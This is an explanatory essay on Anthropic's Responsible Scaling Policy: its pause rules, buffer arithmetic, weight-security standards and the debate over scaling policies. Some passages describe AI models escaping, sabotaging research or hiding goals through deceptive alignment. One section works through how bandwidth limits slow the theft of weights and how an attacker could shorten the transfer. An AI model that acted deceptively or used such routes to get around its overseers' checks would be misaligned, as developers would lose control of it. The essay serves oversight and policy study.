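# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy on pausing training and securing model weights

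## What the policy required before training could continue

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. In it, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, ties the training, storage and release of new models to tests and safeguards. Version 1 (Anthropic, 2023) was written with a focus on disasters that kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

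Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer's safeguards. Version 1 therefore separated deployment risks, which arise from using a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing one. Containment risks included the possibility that a thief might use the model to build weapons or that the model might escape during internal use. The policy applied containment measures to training and deployment measures to release.

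AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on biosafety levels, determined how strict the policy's requirements were. ASL-1 models, such as a chess program, clearly posed no catastrophic risk. ASL-2 models, such as Claude 2, showed early signs of dangerous ability. ASL-3 models substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had low-level autonomy. Anthropic offered only guesses about ASL-4. From version 2 of the policy, the levels referred only to safeguards rather than models.

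Since version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have decided whether a model may go ahead. The board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the versions:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
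| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New testing rules |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifications |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Stronger role for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised automated-research threshold |

Version 3.4 was apparently still current in November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that the newest item on the policy page that month was an August risk report.

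### The pause in version 1

In version 1 of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever it could build more capable models sooner than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. A pause would start if the required safeguards were missing and end once they were in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It reasoned that a pause gives a developer an incentive to solve the safety problem, since only then can it resume scaling, and that the developer can use its strongest permitted models to help.

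The commitment required Anthropic to have ASL-3 containment measures, mostly protection of the weights against theft, before it trained an ASL-3 model, and ASL-3 deployment measures before it deployed one.

When a model triggers one of the ASL-3 warning tests during training, training can continue if the containment measures already exist and Anthropic makes sure they are in use. If the measures don't exist, training stops while staff assess how dangerous the model is, and the next step depends on what they conclude.

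Anthropic may conclude that the test was too cautious and that the model is far from ASL-3. It then writes new tests and amends the policy before training resumes. This is the quickest way out of a pause and also the easiest to abuse, because the company that wants to resume is the one judging whether the test was too cautious. Version 1 included some safeguards against this. The board had to approve any amendment after consulting the trust, and Anthropic had to record the amendment in the public document before it took effect.

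If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic had to keep training paused until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4, including tests for it, before first training an ASL-3 model.

If the model has already passed the next level during training, which the policy was meant to prevent, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others meet to decide whether the danger merits deleting the weights. Anthropic then conducts a post-mortem and changes the policy, for instance to require more frequent tests.

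The last branch covered a model that customers were already using. If it became apparent that earlier tests had failed to reveal the model's full capabilities and that it could pass the evaluations, Anthropic would stop taking new customers for it and check existing uses for serious risks. The company did not expect to withdraw such a model in most cases. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

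A pause costs money, and in version 1 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" to support a halt in training or a long delay between training and release. During the halt, it would work on the missing safeguards while its partners kept the models they already had. Anthropic gave no figure for the reserve or the number of months it should cover, so an outsider could hardly have checked the promise. In version 2, Anthropic dropped this promise and committed to internal procedures for a pause, exercises to rehearse them, and an effort to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might come.

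### How much room the safety buffer left

It is hard to stop training exactly at the level of concern, because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious test can take a long time. The test may need its own fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task). Anthropic therefore measured training scale in effective compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as if they were extra computing power, and designed the tests to trigger early, at about one sixth of the level of concern. The policy required tests at every 4x increase in effective compute.

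Call the trigger 1, which puts the level of concern at 6. The awkward case is a model that stands at 0.99 when its test comes round. It raises no alarm, and training may run on for another factor of 4. At the next test it stands at 3.96, the alarm goes off, and training stops. What remains is

6 ÷ 3.96 ≈ 1.5.

The nominal buffer was 6x, but in the worst case Anthropic could rely on only 1.5x. Testing at every 2x, which the company thought might suit higher levels, would have left 3x. The 1.5x margin had to cover several things, including error in the tests and the training that continued while they ran, which was the buffer's stated purpose. If a test understates a model's ability by more than a factor of 1.5, a model that seems to be just under the trigger can be past the level of concern by the next test.

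A model can also gain abilities through post-training, the work done after its main training run, which includes fine-tuning, better prompts, and software that lets the model use tools. Version 1 counted a model as ASL-3 if the best techniques known at the time could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the training cost, so a model's classification could change while its weights stayed the same. A footnote to version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) informally estimates the gains from post-training at roughly 3x a year. At that rate, three months bring a gain of 1.32x, and the worst-case model reaches 3.96 × 1.32 ≈ 5.2 on a scale where 6 is the level of concern. That leaves a margin of about 15%, which disappears about four and a half months after the starting point.

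This is presumably why version 1 also required tests every three months, regardless of compute. By the informal estimate of 3x a year, that is just often enough. But 3x is an average, and progress is uneven. A single 2x improvement published the week after a test would use up the whole margin. A pause in training would not have prevented this either, because a paused model's weights become more dangerous as outsiders learn to get more out of similar models. That matters a good deal if training was paused because someone might steal the weights.

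In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. And in one domain nobody had explicitly designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer, because the methods of the time could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case, which is plausible for the models of 2024. The last problem is still the most important, because it means that the 6 in the calculation above was an unmeasured target in that domain.

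The autonomy tests were only loosely tied to the buffer. In its appendix to version 1, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic chose the 50% mark to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation showing that passing half of five tasks corresponds to a sixth of a level of danger.

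### What version 2 changed in the tests

Version 2 dropped the fixed 6x buffer because, Anthropic said, the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The bigger change was to the burden of proof. Training under version 1 continued until a model passed a preset test, whereas version 2 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

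To make the case, staff had to map the likely ways an attacker could do harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills. They had to test versions of the model without safety training, since a thief could remove that training. Testers also had to have the resources of a realistic attacker, and staff had to forecast informally how results would change before the next round. If the case failed, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even if no test had shown that it had.

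On paper this is stricter than a preset test, because doubt counts against the model, but it is also harder for outsiders to check. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case was good enough, and they informed the board and the trust before deployment. The board no longer approved the tests in advance. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for that, and that preset tests could miss new risks or be far more cautious than the real threshold required.

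Version 2 loosened the schedule by requiring a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute or after six months, rather than three, of post-training improvements, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That complaint is fair, but the longer interval allows more growth between assessments. At a rate of 3x a year, six months of post-training improvements are worth 1.73x, so a model could gain 4 × 1.73 ≈ 6.9x between assessments, which is more than the old buffer would have covered. The new schedule was safe only if a model was about seven times below a threshold when it was cleared, and version 2 did not set a numerical margin. If a model was only just below the threshold, the officer "may choose" to allow less than the usual 4x of further training, but was not required to.

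Under version 1, success on the two-to-eight-hour tasks triggered ASL-3 and would have stopped training. Version 2 instead made success on a wide range of such tasks, now in software engineering, a checkpoint that would not stop training. On reaching it, Anthropic would test further and aim to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 Security Standard (the new name for the measures that protect the weights). The company had concluded that such abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It may well have been right, but it was changing its own threshold as its models approached it, and outsiders had only its word that the old threshold was wrong.

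### When the safeguards were late

Section 6.2 of version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic had them. The wording was the same in version 2.0 and version 2.2 (2025).

Anthropic would first turn to interim measures. The chief executive and the officer could approve measures that were faster or simpler to put in place, as long as they gave the same assurance as the standard. For the weights, Anthropic's example was storage in an isolated, single-purpose network. For a model in use, Anthropic might block certain answers or have a weaker model handle some subjects. If no interim measure could adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. In version 1, Anthropic had left the decision on deletion to a meeting, but in version 2 it wrote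 that it "will delete model weights". It added that this should rarely be necessary, which is probably right given how much interim measures could cover.

The pause now applied to the next model, so Anthropic would not train anything with capabilities comparable to or greater than those of the model that needed ASL-3 security, where "comparable" meant 1x or more in effective compute. For example, a finished model A might need ASL-3 security that the company does not yet have, while a model B has reached 60% of A's effective compute in pretraining, the long first phase of training. Anthropic would store A's weights in the isolated network and continue training B until it matched A's effective compute. It would then pause B's training until it had implemented the ASL-3 security standard and established that the standard was sufficient for B.

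Version 1 was meant to stop model A partway through training, before it became dangerous. Version 2 accepted that A might be finished before anyone knew it needed more protection, and focused on keeping the problem from growing. This is much easier for a company to accept, because the security team can work while model B is still less capable than A. If they finish before B matches A, the company doesn't have to pause any training.

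### Security ready, misuse safeguards not

A footnote to the pretraining rule (number 14 in version 2.0 and number 13 in version 2.2) allowed paused training to continue once Anthropic met the ASL-3 Security Standard, "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied". The Deployment Standard consists of measures to prevent catastrophic misuse by a model's users, inside or outside the company.

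Version 2 required both standards for a model if Anthropic could not rule out that it would help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If the weights of such a model were secure but testers kept finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around the model's refusals), Anthropic could not release it generally until it fixed the problem or found an equally good interim measure. Staff could still use the model under access controls and monitoring. Training could also continue, both for this model and for a successor with two or four times its effective compute. A new assessment would be due at four times the compute, but only a threshold that required security beyond ASL-3 could stop training, not the unsolved jailbreaks. In principle, Anthropic could have trained several generations of models without any of them being fit for release.

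The main text differs from the footnote. In section 4.3, Anthropic wrote that it might deploy *and train* models above a threshold once it had met the required safeguards, and that otherwise it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". For the weapons threshold, those safeguards included both standards, so somebody who read only the main text would reasonably conclude that training could not continue while jailbreaks remained unsolved. The footnote is more specific and presumably prevails. Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, version 2 left its interpretation to the officer or the chief executive.

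The footnote's rule goes back to version 1, which also made resuming training depend on containment measures alone. A decent argument for the rule is that a weak filter against dangerous questions harms nobody if outsiders can neither query the model nor steal it, and the people building a better filter need the model to test it on.

The argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside the company. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and gets rewards for good ones, is itself a kind of use. Version 1 treated it that way, and its ASL-3 deployment measures required Anthropic to log those outputs and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by the model to act in the world. Footnote 13 allowed training to continue even if the Deployment Standard was not met.

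The pretraining rule tied the pause to the security standard alone, which left the widest gap at the threshold that versions 2.1 and 2.2 called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model at that level required ASL-3 security and, in place of the Deployment Standard, a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. When Anthropic explained why it had narrowed the security standard in version 2.2, it wrote that the threats at this threshold generally involve AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company and do not depend on the theft of weights. Protection against theft does little to prevent such sabotage, but if the written case had been missing, only the general sentence in section 4.3 would have held up training.

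## How the policy protected model weights from theft

Anthropic made weight security a condition of training because a thief can undo the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In version 1, Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning could almost certainly do this for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. A thief could also steal a copy made before safety training began. The policy therefore classified a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities at any stage of training, regardless of whether it refused harmful requests.

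Theft is also harder to undo than misuse through the company's own products. When somebody finds a jailbreak, Anthropic can strengthen its filters within days or weeks, but it can't patch or recall a stolen copy of the model on someone else's servers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that making a biological weapon is a long process that often fails, so an attacker needs repeated help and a single leaked answer would help little. Stolen weights would provide that help for as long as the attacker needed it.

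### Which attackers each standard had to stop

The ASL-2 Security Standard had to stop most opportunistic attackers, who take whatever is easy to reach. It called for measures any careful software company would take, such as security training, disk encryption and access based on a person's job, plus strict rules on where copies of the weights could be kept. Version 1 also called for monitoring against distillation, in which outsiders train their own model on another model's answers. Anthropic dropped this measure in version 2 because models at this level had not yet reached harmful thresholds.

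Under version 1, ASL-3 security was meant to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed and to prevent states from stealing the weights "without significant expense". In version 2, Anthropic instead listed the attackers the standard covered: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

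Anthropic called this a clarification, but it removed the aim of making theft expensive for a determined state. The company reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to such attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a government with its own weapons scientists, which has little use for a model that helps people with an undergraduate degree. But it doesn't address the risk that a state could pass the stolen weights to an armed group, publish them, or lose them to another thief.

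ASL-4 was meant to prevent states from stealing model weights. In version 1, Anthropic suggested that theft should be prohibitively costly for them, even with help from many employees and the model itself. This might require rooms built to intelligence agency standards, new security research and several years of planning. In versions 2.1 and 2.2, Anthropic stated little more than that ASL-4 would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. In February 2026, it still described the higher ASLs as largely undefined.

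The missing definition drew criticism when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites the company's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. According to the changelog, however, Anthropic said it would no longer keep a commitment to define tests for the next level in advance only in version 2.1, at the end of March 2025, less than two months before the release.

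RAND, an American research institute, published a finer scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, whose authors had advised Anthropic on the measures in version 1. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, also go by the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop. They correspond only roughly to Anthropic's:

| RAND level | Attacker | Nearest Anthropic standard |
|---|---|---|
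| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | ASL-2 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | ASL-3, with gaps on insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | ASL-4 as described in 2025 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | ASL-4 as sketched in 2023 |

### The ASL-3 measures of May 2025

To meet the ASL-3 Security Standard under version 2, Anthropic had to work out how each kind of attacker might reach the weights and keep that analysis current. It had to control access to the weights, secure the supply chain for the software and hardware used to build models, watch for intruders and set traps for them. Independent experts had to check the analysis and try to break in. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees working in security and related areas.

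Version 1 had been more specific. For instance, employees were to access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and security staff were to sweep the offices for signs of intrusion. Anthropic replaced such details with general outcomes so that it could adapt its defences, which is reasonable in a field where attacks change quickly. But an outsider can more easily check whether a company allows downloads than whether it is "highly protected".

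Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Claude Opus 4 was the first model under the new protections. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them and called the step precautionary. It said it could not rule out the need, however, and under version 2 of the policy this meant it could release the model only if it met the standard.

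Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. It had considered four ways an attacker could get in: through an employee's device, a supplier's software, a physical break-in or a cloud server. The attacker would then have to gain wider access and get the weights out. On employees' devices, the company allowed only approved programs to run. It required extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code and used Claude to help review the routine ones.

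Two-person authorisation protects the weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs to deceive or recruit somebody else. The permission expires automatically.

The more unusual measure limits outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It exploits the fact that the weights of a large model are a very large file. Anthropic has not published its limits, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the limit is 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second. Copying them out takes

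8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds,

or about nine days. At one gigabit per second, it would take a little over two hours.

A nine-day transfer time helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. An attacker can shorten that time by storing each weight less precisely. A copy a quarter of the size, which may work nearly as well, would get out in a little over two days. The limit has to apply to all outgoing channels combined, since ten channels at 10 megabits per second each would cut the original nine days to less than one. The limit also can't be too strict, because the model's answers have to get out as well. Ten megabits per second carries about 1.25 million characters of plain text each second, which may not be enough for a service with millions of users.

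Anthropic described its bandwidth controls as preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken into much of its network. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5% minimum, and counted the commitment as fulfilled. The figure measures effort and is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to steal. Anthropic's list of remaining tasks is more informative, because it included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Some exceptions are normal in any large organisation, but Anthropic did not say how many there were or whether any affected the weights.

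### The insider change of version 2.2

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the announcement, Anthropic narrowed the standard it was about to meet. The standard had previously excluded, explicitly, only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

A footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. An insider with neither kind of access is "basic." For example, if an engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude made a clumsy attempt to sell a copy of the weights to a competitor, the standard covered this under version 2.1 but not under version 2.2. Version 2.2 still covered an employee in the sales department, who would first have to break in.

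Anthropic gave two reasons that apply to weapons. First, the danger at this level came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. Second, relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much.

The argument that theft matters little because jailbreaks are likelier would also be a reason to relax the protection against criminals and corporate spies, but Anthropic kept that protection. A single theft can also give many people a model without safeguards if the thief publishes the weights. In its activation report eight days later, Anthropic named stolen weights as a route to the persistent access on which its weapons scenarios depended.

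The second reason is better, because employees with access are known to the company, have a lot to lose and leave traces, and a standard that had to stop every one of them would be very demanding. But it depends on how many people have such access, and Anthropic gave no number. "Systems that process model weights" could include most of the machines researchers use to train and test models. An insider with access is also already past many of the defences that an outside attacker has to get through.

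Anthropic could be accused of weakening the requirement because it could not meet it, and the timing is consistent with that. The company wanted to release Claude Opus 4, it could not show that the model was safe under ASL-2, and the old wording required protection against its own engineers. In its favour, Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons in a public changelog, as the policy required. Two-person authorisation also gives some protection against the people whom version 2.2 excluded, so Anthropic's practice was probably better than the minimum it had set. The change may have been an honest correction of a rule that was stricter than intended, but even then Anthropic should have made it well before a release that depended on it.

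The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 56 Google Releases Veo 3* (2025) presented Claude Opus 4 as showing the danger of relying on voluntary governance. The insider change supports that view, because no regulator or outside auditor had to approve the narrower standard.

### Who counts as an insider at a cloud provider

Anthropic also offers its models through cloud companies, whose employees run the machines that hold the weights. Version 1 required contracts that bound these partners to the same or similar security measures. Version 2 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 criteria in a partner's environment. Anthropic's May 2025 report lists the controls partners must have, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insider threats and approval for access to model deployments.

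Neither document specifies how the list of attackers applies to a partner's staff. Some cloud providers, such as Google, develop competing models. If an engineer at one of these providers copied the weights on the employer's behalf, this would look like corporate espionage, which the standard covers. If the same engineer acted alone, using access that came with the job, the theft might be out of scope under the footnote on insiders, which doesn't specify whether "insider" includes people who work for another company.

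The stricter reading would be very hard to satisfy, because Anthropic would have to be highly protected against a company that owns the building, the servers and much of the software on them. Contracts, logs and encryption make such a theft riskier for the provider, but they don't give Anthropic physical control of the servers. The looser reading leaves a large gap in the standard where many of the weights are stored. Anthropic could have specified which reading it meant by adding one sentence to the footnote.

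### Security under version 3

In Version 3, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3 separately describes what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not promise to do alone.

The difference is largest for more capable models. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, while its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. For models that can automate AI research, it again recommends about SL4, and adds that even insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.2, by contrast, treated an ordinary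 engineer with server access as out of scope.

When Anthropic explained the new approach in February 2026, it cited RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise SL5 but a weaker reason not to promise SL4, which is the level Anthropic recommends, and the announcement cites no finding that SL4 is out of reach.

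The company has a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals in place of a higher standard. In the 19 October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It had just added the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. It also wants central records of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for signs of theft or sabotage by people or other AI systems.

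These dates are late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 to the industry once systems can do this, which may be months before its main security goal is due.

The more ambitious work was in two "moonshot" projects, described in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). One tested what research would be like under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader list of improvements. Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had left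 out most of the physical security controls in the original plan.

The other project produced a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This protects against an attacker who secretly alters or replaces a model, but not against one who copies it. In February, Anthropic had also considered continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and a system that would prevent even its researchers from accessing the weights directly. Either would have addressed the threat from the insiders whom Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3's scope. It chose neither as a moonshot, though it may be pursuing them elsewhere.

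The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the roadmap contains "public goals" and no commitments. Anthropic did change the deadline and reduce the scope of the isolated-network project without breaking any rule. But it published both changes, which is the only reason outsiders know about them. Outsiders can't track the main list of improvements in the same way, because Anthropic has withheld details that might help attackers.

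In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, partly to improve the security of the weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as explaining that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave protection against theft as the reason in its share prospectus. Anthropic evidently considered its existing ASL-3 protections too weak for the new model.

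## The argument that scaling policies are "pauses done right"

In 2023, many people who feared advanced AI wanted governments to pause its development. Some supporters of Anthropic's policy argued that it offered a better way to get a pause. Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, made this case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He disclosed his job and his role in the drafting at the top of the post.

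Hubinger defended the general idea rather than Anthropic's version of it. Under such policies, developers would scale their models only as far as tests allowed, and governments would later make the policies compulsory. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which defined the term, the testing organisation METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Akash Wasil and Joe Collman wrote some of the most detailed objections in the comments under Hubinger's post.

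### Testing what a model can do

Hubinger started from a distinction he had drawn in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A capability test measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers, while a safety test measures when it would try. He thought that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make capability tests reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to make reliable safety tests. He expected capability tests to be enough for a while, because whether a model would try to take over matters little while it plainly couldn't succeed.

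Collman objected that a scaling policy takes effect only if the developer detects an ability and realises that it is dangerous, and either step can fail. For example, if no tester had thought to ask models to reason step by step, the tests would have missed every ability that this technique brings out. To avoid such gaps, testers would need methods as good as any that people might invent later.

Hubinger replied that capability testing was mostly solved in theory and needed to be implemented well. In another exchange about the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages, he conceded that his original claim was probably too strong. He suggested addressing the problem in the policy. Once a model became good enough at correcting itself, the developer would release it only for uses where the developer could test the surrounding software in advance.

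Anthropic's review of its first year supports both of them. Some of the company's tests had left out step-by-step prompting, the technique in Collman's example. The technique was well known in the field by then, so the failure was in implementation, not theory, but a pause still depends on the tests that staff actually run.

Hubinger also expected dangerous abilities to rise together, so developers could measure whichever ones policymakers found most convincing. Another commenter doubted that this would last, because developers who need to pass a test will try to suppress the abilities it measures, and those abilities may then reveal little about the others.

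### Agreeing to future costs

Companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than profits they already have. Hubinger therefore thought they would accept a policy whose strictest rules applied only to later models. Such a policy also has no downside for people who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous, because if they are right, those rules never take effect.

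Eventually, pausing would mean giving up present profits rather than future ones. Collman feared that companies would then reinterpret the rules and carry on, with governments' approval, on the grounds that they were doing everything practical. He also thought that Anthropic's promise to manage its finances for a pause suggested a pause of six months, when one could last ten years. A company that can't afford a ten-year pause has a reason to set requirements it can meet sooner.

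Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said he had written the post partly to bring more public scrutiny to the policies. Scrutiny helps, but it is a weak safeguard when a company needs revenue from its next model to cover its costs.

Another critic doubted that Anthropic would have to pause, since it could complete its security checklist and keep training. A prediction market at the time put the chance of a pause of at least a month at 35%. A defender answered that the policy was supposed to work this way, because a developer that finishes its safeguards early has earned the right to continue. That is a fair answer if the checklist is demanding enough, but if it is too easy, the developer never pauses and the public can't tell why.

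### From voluntary promises to law

Hubinger argued that voluntary commitments are among the best ways to shape regulation. If 80% of companies have adopted a standard and the rest are "charging ahead recklessly", a government can simply impose the standard on everyone. Early successes would also give the policy's supporters more political influence.

Wasil worried that policymakers would think too highly of the policies. He wanted developers to name their tests, say what they would do if a model failed them, and explain why their safeguards would work. He found Anthropic's commitments much vaguer. Collman thought a policy that looked adequate to governments but wasn't would be worse than an obviously bad one.

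Another commenter defended Anthropic, arguing that nobody knew how to write the policy Wasil wanted. Wasil agreed that the problem was hard, but he saw this as a reason to tell governments that nobody could yet scale safely, instead of recommending scaling policies to them.

Hubinger answered that weak rules would make stronger ones easier to pass. He expected new opportunities for legislation to arise in rapid succession as AI became more important to the economy. He thought his opponents disagreed mainly because they expected AI to advance so quickly that governments would get no second chance. This is probably the main point of disagreement, because someone who expects ten years of gradual progress can accept a poor first law in a way that someone who expects two years can't.

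### Understanding a model or stopping

Capability tests are no longer enough once a model might be able to take over. Hubinger was particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. He wanted developers to show that they understood such a model well enough to rule this out. They might do so through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. A developer that couldn't show this would have to stop scaling and move its resources into interpretability.

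No such test existed. Hubinger wanted policies to include "an explicitly empty hole" where researchers could put one later. Collman thought a blank space would invite weak substitutes, because companies that define the requirement only when they are close to needing it will tend to choose the strictest one that still lets them continue.

Hubinger replied that any test written in 2023 would be too easy to game. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he had similarly warned that developers would have little reason to investigate whether a model was deceptive if people treated it as safe once it passed an outside auditor's behavioural tests.

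Collman suggested leaving the test blank but deciding in advance what it had to establish and who could approve it. For example, a policy could require the agreement of at least two of three named researchers outside the company. This seems to answer Hubinger's point, because nobody has to write a bad test early and the developer can't approve a later one alone. It would also have been very hard to get a company to accept this, and Anthropic left approval of its own tests to its board.

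### When a pause should end

Hubinger's post called scaling policies "pauses done right" in its title. He argued that anyone who wants a pause, and not a permanent stop, must have some idea of when it should end. They can write that condition into a scaling policy and campaign for the policy. He considered calls for a "pause" too vague for a government to act on.

Several commenters pointed out that a pause can be specific. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That request specifies which systems it covers, when the halt begins and its minimum length. Hubinger asked what would happen after six months. One defender of the letter conceded that the conditions for resuming might well look like a scaling policy, but wanted training to stop until countries had agreed on them.

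So both sides could accept the same conditions and still disagree about what developers should do before anyone has met those conditions, or even written them. A scaling policy lets developers keep training until a test shows danger, while a moratorium makes them wait until somebody shows that continuing is safe. Hubinger's argument about resumption doesn't settle which is better.

An indefinite pause can be specific too. Another commenter proposed an initial 20-year halt, first to the manufacture of advanced AI chips, then to work on better algorithms, and finally to scaling. Hubinger sympathised with people who wanted a full stop but thought it unrealistic, at least for the time being. He expected any full stop to come through scaling policies with thresholds that were nearly impossible to meet. He said he would campaign for a six-month pause if he thought that would reduce the risk more.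 His case is therefore a judgement about politics, and it depends less than the title suggests on the claim that other pauses are incoherent.

### What the other defenders wanted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the least sympathetic to a broader pause. On a podcast in October 2023, he described it as one extreme and building and releasing AI as fast as possible as the other. He had some sympathy with the fear behind it but said the position didn't make much sense to him.

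A few weeks later he presented the policy to governments at the Bletchley Park summit. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argued that computing power for AI was growing eightfold each year, while nobody could predict when a particular dangerous skill would appear. He compared this to a new car model that might unexpectedly sprout a rocket booster. He concluded that developers needed to test often and prepare a response in advance. Missing a safety deadline would affect whether Anthropic could train and sell models, so every team had a reason to help meet it.

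Amodei called scaling policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) took the same position.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who posted both the policy and Amodei's remarks online, focused on how the policy would work, which he could discuss without taking a position on a global pause. He did not expect the first models that triggered the ASL-3 tests to pose serious risks without further improvements, because Anthropic had set the thresholds conservatively. The announcement he posted also expressed hope for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems.

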